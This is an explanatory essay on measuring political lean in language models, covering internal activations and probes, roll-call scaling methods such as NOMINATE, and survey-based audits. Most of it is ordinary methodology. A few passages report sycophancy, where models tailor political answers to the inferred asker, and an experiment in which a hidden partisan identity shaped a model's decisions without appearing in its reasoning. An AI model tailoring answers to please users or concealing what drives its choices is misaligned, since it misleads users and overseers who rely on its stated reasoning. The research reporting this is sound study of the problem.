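# Auditing ideological lean in language models through their internal representations

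## What would an audit of a model's ideological lean measure?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them political questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, what a tax reform would do, or which party has the better record on crime. Since about 2023, many studies have audited models for ideological lean, that is, tried to measure whether their answers favour one side. Most audits give the model a questionnaire and score its replies. Fewer examine the numbers that the model computes while it processes political text.

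Political scientists measure ideology with tools such as roll-call scaling, which places legislators on a left-right line by comparing their recorded votes. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) criticized research on the politics of language models for overlooking decades of such work, and they scaled models' answers alongside legislators' votes. Scaling a model's internal representations would be a further step.

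### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Most large models today are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and political researchers often use, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

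An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. For a sentence of 20 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, produces 640 lists of 4,096 numbers each. The sentence has no single activation, so an auditor has to choose which token and layer to read.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in the terms that most of this research uses. Each word position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between word positions. In the phrase "abolish the estate tax", for example, a head can carry information from "abolish" to the position of "tax", so that the vector there represents a proposal to end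 the tax and not only the tax. The layer's MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, then transforms the result.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write this as an equation. Splitting it in two makes it easier to read:

$$m_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_h Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h}, \qquad r_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)$$

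Here $r_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $x_{\ell,h}$ is the activation of head $h$ in that layer, and the matrix $Q_{\ell,h}$ converts that activation into a vector long enough to add to the stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a closer match gives that token a higher probability of coming next. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three models that Kim and colleagues probed, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 head activations to examine besides the residual stream.

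A single number in the residual stream has no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. To find a political direction, they usually train a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts a label such as a speaker's party from the activations.

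### From base model to instruct model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents but hasn't been trained to answer requests. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a human or another model chose one over the other, and trains the model to produce responses more like the chosen ones. Jurafsky and Martin describe a further stage for reasoning, in which the model practices on problems with checkable answers. The final result is an instruct model, which behaves as an assistant.

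Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished phrases to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of the conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. It continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as the civil liberties group. It completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The instruct model described both organisations from the outside and completed the policy phrases with neutral descriptions or arguments on each side.

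Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation of why this happens. Predicting a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and predicting a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing, so a base model learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete this account is, but it does explain why a base model is awkward to audit. Almost any opening words suggest some author, and the political content of the text the model then writes may belong to that author.

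### Ideology, bias and lean

Political scientists use "ideology" for a pattern of positions that go together. In the United States, a person who wants to abolish the tax on large inheritances is also more likely than average to oppose stricter gun laws, although no logic connects the two. So if you know a few of a person's positions, you can guess the rest fairly well. Positions go together much more consistently among politicians than among the public. Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views. They also note that a person can look moderate on average while holding strong opinions that cancel out. This is a reason to distrust any audit that reports only one number.

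Applied to a model, this definition describes behaviour. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean regularities in the positions a model expresses, without claiming that the model believes anything, much as a scholar can scale a senator's votes without knowing the senator's convictions. Words such as "knowledge" and "stance" should not be taken to imply belief either.

In statistics, "bias" means the gap between an estimate and the true value. Political positions have no true value, and political scientists tend to avoid the phrase "political bias" for that reason. If a model's answers favour keeping the inheritance tax exactly as it is, the model is to the left of a legislator who votes for repeal and to the right of one who wants to double the rate. Neither comparison shows bias until someone specifies which legislator, electorate or rule is the standard. A model's lean is therefore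 the distance and direction of its default stance from a stated reference point. Which reference point should be called "neutral" is a separate dispute.

### Knowledge, simulated perspective and default stance

An audit can pick up three different things. Political knowledge is what a model has learned about who holds which political positions. A simulated perspective is the viewpoint of a speaker the model has to imitate or describe. The default stance is the position a model expresses when the prompt gives no speaker, role or user identity, and it is the only one of the three that bears directly on lean.

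An auditor asks an instruct model whether abolishing the estate tax, the US federal tax on what wealthy people leave at death, is a liberal or a conservative position. The model correctly answers "conservative". When asked for a speech in favour of abolition, it writes a good one. When asked whether the country should abolish the tax, it sets out the arguments on both sides and declines to choose. The model has demonstrated political knowledge and the ability to simulate a perspective, but it has revealed no default stance on the estate tax. It would therefore be a mistake to score the speech as evidence of a conservative lean.

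The same mistake is easier to make with activations. Suppose that, as the model processes the words "abolish the estate tax", its activation moves toward the conservative end of a political direction. That movement alone doesn't show whether the model has classified the proposal, is about to write in a conservative voice, or tends to support the proposal in its own answers. What a probe measures also depends on how researchers build it. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on prompts that asked for a statement by a named member of Congress, so the probes learned to detect a simulated perspective, together with whatever information the model had about that member.

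Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, provide direct evidence that a model's internal representations differ between a simulated perspective and its default. They recorded activations for 9,493 common English words in the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B and measured where each word fell on a liberal-conservative axis and a good-bad axis. When the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.79. With no system prompt, the correlation was 0.02. A researcher who tested only one persona would have reported a strong partisan attachment that the model doesn't show by default.

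The default is not necessarily neutral. A second test in the same experiments measured something different about the model and pointed to a different conclusion. It applied a probe for truth, trained only on uncontroversial statements and without any persona, to the model's activations for disputed claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no system prompt, 98% under the liberal persona and well under 50% under the conservative one. This puts the default much closer to the liberal persona. But the disputed claims covered subjects such as climate change and election fraud, on which the evidence often favours one side, so a high truth score may reflect accuracy and not lean.

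### Why look inside at all

Questionnaires are easy to run and work on any model that answers questions, but the answers depend on how the questions are asked and who asks them. A forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" rules out the balanced reply that many instruct models would otherwise give. Tam suggests that this format may partly explain the left lean in earlier surveys, since the same kind of model hedges when it can write freely. The role a model is given also matters. Aldahoul and colleagues call their estimates "role-conditioned" because they asked models to answer as a voter, a legislator or a judge, though they report broadly similar results without those instructions.

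A model's answers to political questions can change substantially with who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six models from five developers and varied only one introductory sentence. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer the person behind the bare question wanted, the models tended to choose the one Democrats prefer. This complicates the idea of a "default stance", because a model may still assume a particular kind of listener when the user's identity is left out.

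A model can also sound balanced because its developers trained it to. In Tam's comparison, the instruct model wrote balanced text but still had an internal direction that separated Republican from Democratic language. Tam concludes that training cut the link between this partisan structure and the model's output but left the structure in place. The evidence comes from one small model, and the structure may only be political knowledge, which a competent assistant needs. Still, a questionnaire could not have detected it. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal partisan influence either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a partisan identity and told it to hide that identity. The identity never appeared in the reasoning, but it influenced the model's decisions at least about as much as before.

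Activations also depend on context. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights (its stored parameters), so a new role or listener can change the internal measurement as well as the answer. Access is also limited, because outside researchers can record activations only when a developer releases the weights, which excludes most of the commercial models people use.

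There is also a serious case for auditing only outputs, since users read a model's text and never see its residual stream. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the ideology a model expresses matters only insofar as it affects people. In their randomised experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward its measured position, but instructions to argue one side accounted for this shift. When the models had no such instructions, the researchers detected no persuasion and could rule out even the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. If people are not persuaded by a lean that a model expresses in ordinary conversation, there is even less reason to worry about one it never expresses.

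This argument works against treating an internal score as a harm in its own right, but it is weaker against using the score to predict the model's answers. An auditor can test only a few of the prompts, roles and listeners that a model will encounter, so an internal measure would be useful if it predicted how the model will answer in untested cases. Even a measure with clean geometry would add little if it predicted nothing beyond what a questionnaire already shows.

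Researchers can't observe legislators' convictions either, but they can use votes to place legislators on a line accurately enough to predict other votes. Could the same methods, applied to a language model's activations, show where the model places contested positions and whether its default stance leans toward one side?

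## How does roll-call scaling place legislators on a line?

Roll-call scaling starts from a table with one row for each legislator and one column for each recorded vote. A cell contains 1 for Yea, 0 for Nay, or nothing if the legislator didn't vote. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses a table for the US House of 1999–2000 with 440 legislators, 1,073 votes and 444,326 individual choices. The basic calculation uses only the votes, without party labels or descriptions of the bills, and places legislators with similar voting records close together.

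Roll-call scaling also requires an assumption about missing votes. Clinton and Jackman (2009) treat abstentions as missing at random, which means that they carry no information about the legislator's position. A language model that declines to answer the most divisive questions would violate that assumption.

### The spatial model

*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) traces the central idea to the political scientist Duncan MacRae, who suggested in 1958 that each person who makes political choices has a fixed position in a space of one or more dimensions. A legislator's ideal point is the policy they would most like to see. Each vote offers two outcomes, and the legislator tends to choose the one nearer to their ideal point.

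In one dimension, let $\theta_i$ be the ideal point of legislator $i$, $\zeta_j$ the outcome if vote $j$ passes, and $\psi_j$ the outcome if it fails, which is usually the existing law. Clinton and colleagues assume that a legislator's satisfaction with an outcome falls with the square of its distance from the ideal point:

$$U_{\text{Yea}} = -(\theta_i-\zeta_j)^2 + \eta_{ij}, \qquad U_{\text{Nay}} = -(\theta_i-\psi_j)^2 + \nu_{ij}$$

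The random terms $\eta_{ij}$ and $\nu_{ij}$ cover everything else that affects the vote, such as a factory in the legislator's district or a favour owed to a colleague. Leaving them aside, subtract the second expression from the first. The $\theta_i^2$ terms cancel:

$$(\theta_i-\psi_j)^2-(\theta_i-\zeta_j)^2 = 2(\zeta_j-\psi_j)\,\theta_i-(\zeta_j^2-\psi_j^2)$$

What remains is a straight line in $\theta_i$. If the random terms follow a suitable distribution with spread $\sigma_j$, the probability of a Yea is

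$$\Pr(\text{Yea}) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\beta_j\theta_i-\alpha_j), \qquad \beta_j=\frac{2(\zeta_j-\psi_j)}{\sigma_j}, \quad \alpha_j=\frac{\zeta_j^2-\psi_j^2}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\text{logit}^{-1}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Clinton and colleagues mostly use a normal curve instead, which has almost the same shape.

The result is an item response model, the kind testing companies use to estimate each student's ability together with the properties of each exam question. Here, legislators' ideal points replace students' abilities, and votes replace questions. The size of the slope $\beta_j$ measures how sharply a vote separates left from right, and its sign shows which side favours Yea.

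Suppose a bill would move policy to $\zeta = 0.6$ and the existing law is at $\psi = -0.2$. The difference in satisfaction is $1.6\theta - 0.32$, which equals zero at $\theta = 0.2$, halfway between the two outcomes. Legislators to the right of this point, called the vote's cutting point, lean toward Yea, and those to its left lean toward Nay.

| Legislator | $\theta$ | $1.6\theta-0.32$ | Chance of Yea if $\sigma=1$ | Chance of Yea if $\sigma=0.25$ |
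|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.5 | −1.12 | 25% | 1% |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.96 | 72% | 98% |

The legislator on the left is 0.3 from the existing law and 1.1 from the bill, and so usually votes Nay, though how often depends on the random terms.

Under this model, scaling can find the line between a bill's supporters and its opponents, but it can't determine the position of the bill itself. A more drastic bill at 1.0, set against an existing law at −0.6, has the same cutting point of 0.2. Its difference in satisfaction is twice as large for every legislator, so with twice the random spread it would produce the same vote probabilities. This matters for anyone who hopes to use the method to find where a language model places a contested policy.

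A single line described voting in the House of 1999–2000 well. Clinton and colleagues' one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9% of legislators' individual choices, and 1,007 of the 1,073 roll calls clearly separated left from right. Only two of the other 66 were closer than 60–40.

### Estimating everything at once

The votes are the only known quantities in the model. For a Senate with 100 members and 534 votes, Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns: one ideal point per senator and two numbers per vote. A regression could estimate the two numbers for each vote if the ideal points were known, or the ideal points if those numbers were known. Scaling programs therefore start from rough guesses and alternate between the two regressions.

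Clinton and colleagues do this with Bayesian simulation. Their program alternates between drawing plausible values for the ideal points, given the current values for the votes, and drawing plausible values for the votes, given the current ideal points. After many rounds, the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each position is. The draws also give the probability that a senator holds a particular rank. In the Senate of 1999–2000, Susan Collins had a 98% probability of being the 50th senator from the left. But 22 senators had some chance of being the 33rd, whose vote can decide whether a liberal president's veto survives.

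NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985, is older and more widely known. It replaces the squared distance with a bell-shaped curve. In one dimension, the non-random part of a legislator's satisfaction with a Yea outcome is

$$u_{\text{Yea}} = s\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2(\theta_i-\zeta_j)^2\right)$$

where $s$ sets how strongly position counts against the random terms, and $w$ is a salience weight. With more than one dimension, each has its own weight, so that a disagreement about taxes can count for more than an equal disagreement about another subject. The curve flattens far from the ideal point. A legislator who is a long way from both outcomes is therefore nearly indifferent between them, whereas the squared-distance model makes such a legislator ever more certain.

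W-NOMINATE is the version for a single legislature over a limited period. As Poole and colleagues describe it, the program estimates the vote parameters, then the legislators' positions, then the weights, and repeats these steps until the results barely change. By default, it discards votes in which the losing side had less than 2.5% of the total, and it keeps all legislators' positions within a circle of radius 1. Voteview, which publishes the standard scores for Congress, warns that W-NOMINATE scores are not directly comparable between Congresses.

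DW-NOMINATE, where the D stands for "dynamic", was built for comparisons over time. It uses members who served in several Congresses to link one to the next. According to Voteview's *About the project*, its main dimension has run from liberal to conservative for most of American history, while a second has picked up divisions within the parties over matters such as slavery and civil rights. (How many dimensions a language model would need is a separate question.)

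Poole's Optimal Classification, from 2000, makes fewer assumptions. In *Ideal Point Estimation*, Carroll (2023) describes it as a method that divides the space with cutting planes to classify as many votes correctly as possible. In one dimension, it looks for the best order of legislators and the best cutting point for each vote. Suppose five legislators are placed in the order A, B, C, D, E. If A, B and D vote Nay while C and E vote Yea, any cut misclassifies at least one of them. Swapping C and D would allow a single cut to classify all five correctly, so this vote is a reason to swap them, though other votes may favor the original order.

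This procedure produces a ranking without distances. NOMINATE and the Bayesian model also estimate distances, using legislators' departures from the expected pattern. A legislator who sometimes votes on the unexpected side of a cutting point is probably closer to it than one who never does. If everyone always voted for the nearer outcome, there would be no such evidence, and Poole and colleagues report that W-NOMINATE performs poorly on such data.

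With plenty of votes and one dominant dimension, the choice of method makes little difference. Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between their Bayesian scores and W-NOMINATE's for the House of 1999–2000. The two sets of scores differed mainly for the most liberal Democrats, whom the Bayesian model separated better because it kept the lopsided votes.

### Why zero does not mean neutral

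No number of votes can determine the scale's origin, unit or direction, because the votes depend only on relative positions. Adding 1 to every position in the worked example moves the right-hand legislator from 0.8 to 1.8, the bill to 1.6 and the existing law to 0.8. The legislator is still 0.2 from the bill and 1.0 from the existing law, so the predicted vote is the same. Doubling every position also leaves the predicted votes unchanged, provided that the random spread quadruples. So does reversing every sign, which swaps left and right.

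Analysts set the scale's origin, unit and direction by convention. One option is to fix two legislators, for example the liberal Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Another is to give the ideal points a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a comment on Gelman's *Ideal point models*, Simon Jackman pointed out that setting the mean alone leaves the unit open. Setting both the mean and standard deviation still doesn't determine which end is the political right. W-NOMINATE's users decide this by naming a legislator who must have a positive score.

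With two dimensions, the whole map can also be rotated without changing the predicted votes. Clinton and colleagues show that the analyst must then fix the positions of three legislators on both dimensions. A transformer's residual stream can be rotated in the same way.

The zero point is therefore set by convention. Suppose five legislators score −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0. If the two on the right retire and the analyst recentres the scale on the other three, the legislator who scored 0 now scores 0.5, even though their votes haven't changed. Published scores shift in a similar way, but less. According to Voteview, adding a new Congress slightly changes the average of each dimension and the scores of recent members. If a language model scored −0.3 on a scale built from senators' votes, that would place it relative to those senators, but it wouldn't show that the model was 0.3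 away from neutral.

The scores can also reflect party pressure as well as conviction. Clinton and colleagues warn that if party leaders push their members to vote together, the estimated positions will show the parties further apart than their members' own preferences would put them. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* recommends "ideal point" as a more neutral term than "ideology score" for this reason.

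### Placing different bodies on one scale

In May 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues wanted to know whether his ideal point also moved, but the Senate voted on different bills before and after the switch. If the proposals had become more liberal on average, the voting record would look the same as if every senator had moved to the right by the same amount. They therefore gave the senators' ideal points the same mean and spread in both periods and measured only changes relative to other senators. Jeffords moved left. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader because of the switch, went from about the 10th most liberal senator to the 41st. His new role may explain this shift better than a change in his convictions.

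Comparing two separate bodies is harder still. Poole and colleagues explain that W-NOMINATE can't place two groups in one space if no legislator links them. Voteview linked the House and Senate through 650 people who had served in both. It scaled the two chambers as if they were one legislature and assumed that each of these people kept the same ideal point for an entire career.

Bridging items, which are questions or votes that both groups answer, can also link the groups. Several studies in Carroll's bibliography connect different groups. Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty used a survey of candidates to place state legislators on the same scale as members of Congress. Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron combined a public survey with legislative votes and concluded that members of Congress are more extreme than voters.

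Arithmetic shows how a bridge works. Suppose two items have cutting points of −0.3 and 0.2 on a scale for the House, and −0.3 and 0.7 on a separate scale for survey respondents. The gap between them is 0.5 on one scale and 1.0 on the other, so the survey scale has units half as large. The conversion is

$$\theta_{\text{survey}} = 0.3 + 2\,\theta_{\text{House}}$$

and a respondent at 0.9 on the survey scale belongs at 0.3 on the House scale. In practice, analysts usually estimate everything together and require each bridging item to have the same $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ in both groups.

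That requirement is the weak point, because the item has to mean the same thing to both groups. A House member votes on a bill hundreds of pages long, after amendments and under pressure from party leaders, while a survey respondent reads two sentences about it. Suppose respondents imagine a milder bill than the real one, at 0.2 instead of 0.6. With the existing law at −0.2, their cutting point is 0 instead of 0.2. Respondents whose true position is 0 will split evenly, but the joint scale will place them at 0.2, because that is the cutting point for the real bill. If every bridging item is off by the same amount, the whole public will appear 0.2 further right than it is, and the error will look the same as a real difference of opinion.

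Jeffrey Lewis and Chris Tausanovitch have raised this objection to comparisons of legislators with the public, and Carroll lists a 2016 article by Stephen Jessee that explores the problem and proposes remedies. The problem can be worse when thousands of respondents share a scale with a hundred senators, because the respondents' answers largely determine the properties of the bridging items, and the resulting scale may fit the senators poorly.

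Clinton and colleagues ran into the same limit within a single chamber. They added a term for party pressure, so that a legislator's net preference for Yea became

$$\beta_j\theta_i-\alpha_j+\delta_jD_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $D_i$ is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random. If every vote has its own $\delta_j$, one can move all Democrats along the line and adjust the $\delta_j$ to compensate, and the predictions stay the same. The parties are comparable only if the analyst can name some votes on which $\delta_j$ is zero.

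More bridging items allow a partial check. A conversion formula can fit any two pairs of cutting points perfectly, but it may not fit a third, and a poor fit shows that at least one item works differently in the two groups. The check can't detect a shift that affects every item equally. Any scaling of language models' answers alongside legislators' votes, like that of Aldahoul and colleagues, depends on the same assumption. A model that answers Yea to a short summary of a bill may not be answering the question that the senators faced.

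### When both extremes vote against the middle

In the item response model, the chance of a Yea either rises or falls steadily from left to right, but real votes don't always follow that pattern. Early in 2019, the House voted on a bill to prevent a partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it contained no money for a border wall, while some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did too little to cut funding for border detention. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) uses this as an example of legislators voting the same way for opposite reasons.

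In a well-known error, such votes led NOMINATE to rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, as only the 29th most liberal of 56 new House Democrats, although she supported the Green New Deal and abolishing the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Voteview traced the error to a handful of votes. On one spending bill, she was the only Democrat to vote Nay, and only ten Republicans voted Yea. NOMINATE put the probability of her vote below 2%, even given her moderate estimated position.

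A few votes can have this effect because surprising votes count for so much. Suppose that moving a member toward the centre raises the probability of a lone dissent from 0.3% to 10%, which makes the member's record about 33 times more likely. If the same move lowers the probability of each of 100 party-line votes from 99.9% to 99%, those votes together make the record only about 2.5 times less likely, so the estimate still moves to the centre. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) explains that the estimates for Ocasio-Cortez's allies Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib also moved there after the four became the only Democrats to oppose a border funding bill.

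Political scientists noticed the error because the four, known as "the Squad", had a public record of speeches and policy proposals that contradicted their scores. An auditor of a language model usually has no comparable record to check the score against.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's remedy is an unfolding model, in which support peaks at some position and falls off on both sides. It distinguishes four hidden responses: Nay from the left, Yea from the left, Yea from the right and Nay from the right. The observed vote merges them into two. If $d$ is the legislator's distance to the right of the peak, $a$ sets how sharply the item separates positions and $t$ sets how wide the zone of support is, then

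$$\Pr(\text{Yea}) = \frac{e^{a(d-t)}+e^{a(2d-t)}}{1+e^{a(d-t)}+e^{a(2d-t)}+e^{3ad}}$$

With $a=1$ and $t=-1$, the chance of a Yea is 73% at the peak, 29% two units away on either side and 12% three units away. If the peak lies far beyond all the legislators, they are all on the same side of it, and the model behaves like the ordinary one. In simulated data without any two-sided opposition, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that the two models' estimates correlated at 0.999.

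Their model ranked the Squad as the most liberal members of the 2019–2020 House and detected two-sided opposition on nearly 17% of votes. However, it handles only one dimension, takes longer to run, and could misclassify another trait, such as low party loyalty, as two-sided opposition if that trait was especially common at the extremes.

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, explain the same votes differently. They argue that some members vote Nay on bills they prefer to the existing law to express frustration with a timid proposal or with their party's leaders. When at least 90% of the majority party votes Yea, their model gives each member of that party an individual probability of voting Nay in protest, regardless of the member's ideal point. The model can therefore distinguish Ocasio-Cortez, who protested often, from Barbara Lee, a similarly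 liberal Democrat who did not. The unfolding model assigns the same chance of dissent to any two members at the same position.

In the House of 2021–2022, a standard item response model ranked the Squad, by then six members, between 56th and 187th most liberal. Fowler and Lewis's model placed them among the seven most liberal. Fowler and Lewis also compared their scores and Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's with scores based on campaign donations, and their own agreed better in 7 of 10 Congresses. This supports the protest explanation only modestly, since donations are also an imperfect measure of ideology. Protest votes made up fewer than 1 in 500 of all the votes they studied, going back to the 1880s, so a very small share of unusual votes can badly misplace particular members.

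Questionnaires are open to the same error. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery asked 2,621 people about immigration. One statement expressed satisfaction with how strictly the country was enforcing its immigration laws, and people who wanted more deportations and people who wanted fewer could both disagree with it. A standard model treated such moderate statements as almost uninformative, while the unfolding model could use them. The correlation with people's self-described ideology rose only slightly here, from 0.618 to 0.627. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) have since worked on unfolding models for graded survey answers, and they caution that adding dimensions to a standard model often fails to fix the poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret. If a language model disagrees with a moderate statement, that answer alone doesn't show which side it disagrees from.

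## What do surveys and simulated votes say about where models stand?

An auditor can simulate a voting record for a language model by asking it how it would vote. Aldahoul and colleagues described 1,221 bills on which Congress had voted since 2007 to 43 models, told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, and let it choose "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain". They left out procedural and committee votes because a short description gives too little context for those. They also had the models play a Supreme Court justice deciding 1,749 of the Court's cases, and a voter answering 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans.

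### Congress, the Supreme Court and the voters

Aldahoul and colleagues used these answers to compare the models with 1,327 members of Congress, 16 justices and the survey's respondents. They used W-NOMINATE for Congress and a Bayesian item response model for the Court. For the survey's respondents, they used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from person to person. That sum captured 32% of the variation in the survey. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on it, and strong Republicans about +4.2.

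| Comparison group | Where the models fall | Models furthest right | Models furthest left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Mostly between the parties | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Supreme Court | All to the left of Roberts and Kennedy | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Voters | All on the Democratic side | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B |

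The order of the models changes from one comparison to the next, which shouldn't happen if all three exercises measured one stable ideology. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models in the simulated congressional votes but among the most liberal in the voter survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE shows the opposite pattern.

Part of the explanation is probably that a bill's description often doesn't reveal which side is the conservative one. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each model's vote +1 if it matched the position of most Republicans and −1 if it matched that of most Democrats. When every answer is +1 or −1, the variance depends only on the average answer $m$:

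$$\text{variance} = 1 - m^2$$

For Supreme Court cases, the median model's variance was 0.99, which corresponds to siding with one party's appointees 55% of the time and the other's 45%. For bills, the variance was 0.66, or a split of about 79 to 21. Aldahoul and colleagues describe both splits as nearly even, which is accurate only for the court cases.

Votes decided by coin flips would also earn a moderate score. At either end of the scale, the statistical model predicts most votes with confidence, and random votes would contradict about half of those predictions, so the best-fitting position is somewhere in the middle. A central score on congressional votes can therefore come from moderate positions or from votes with little political content.

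A model's position on the congressional scale can mean little. Llama 3.2 1B scored at the far left, but when Aldahoul and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, its votes on bills agreed with its earlier ones no better than chance. It was also one of the most Republican-leaning models on a simpler measure, the share of each party that voted the same way as the model.

The scale for the Court includes 40 models and only 16 justices, so it has the weakness of any joint scale on which one group far outnumbers the other. It places Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett closer to the centre than Anthony Kennedy, who was for years the Court's best-known swing vote.

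W-NOMINATE also produced a second dimension for Congress, and Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the models' positions on it as liberal on civil rights. But they also say that the upper end of this dimension represents conservative views and that most models sit above the Republicans, which contradicts that interpretation. Until the contradiction is resolved, the second dimension adds little evidence about where the models stand.

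The voter survey is the clearest of the three because questions about abortion or gun control are easy to place politically. Even the most conservative models answered to the left of the average woman and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

### Do strong opinions cancel out?

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models look moderate only because their strongly partisan positions on different issues offset each other, as they do for many moderate voters. They support this with the variance of each model's 46 survey answers, this time scoring conservative answers +1 and liberal ones −1. The average variance was 0.60 for the models, 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter.

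Offsetting opinions would push the variance up toward 1, so these lower figures suggest that the models' opinions don't offset each other much. By the formula above, a respondent with a variance of 0.60 gives about 82% of answers on one side, compared with 73% for a respondent at 0.79. The typical model is thus about as one-sided as a committed partisan, as Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge when they report the figures.

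The variance also can't show whether opinions are strong, because "Support" and "Oppose" are the only answers and a mild preference counts the same as an extreme one. And since the variance depends only on the average, it adds no information to a count of liberal and conservative answers. A second measure, based on how precisely an item response model locates each respondent, also largely reflects the respondent's position, because precision is greatest where most of the questions have their cutting points.

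Scores for separate issues are better evidence. On a scale from 0 for the average strong Democrat to 1 for the average strong Republican, the median voter stood at about 0.3. Roughly half of the models' positions were below 0, and only about 3% were above 1. The liberal positions were concentrated on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two groups of partisans. A few models combined liberal and conservative positions. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Most models, however, leaned left in the survey, more strongly on some issues than others.

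### The shift from base to instruct models

To find out where this lean comes from, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions from 2022 and 2024 to the base and instruct versions of three models. They asked each question ten times, five with the two answers in one order and five with the order reversed. In each case the instruct version scored further left than the base version, by between 1.0 points (Llama 3.1 70B in 2022) and 3.4 points (Qwen 2.5 7B in 2022). The three base models mostly scored near the centre. In 2022 the instruct versions clustered around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training produce the lean, or at least greatly amplify it.

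The evidence for the models' starting position is weak, because the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as random answering would. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, which chose whichever answer came first on every question. The other three gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so answer order alone doesn't explain their scores.

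*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites work from the same year by Labat and colleagues, who found that base models' survey answers changed too much with the phrasing of the prompt to measure a lean. If so, the size of the shift from base to instruct models is uncertain, but the position of the instruct models is not affected.

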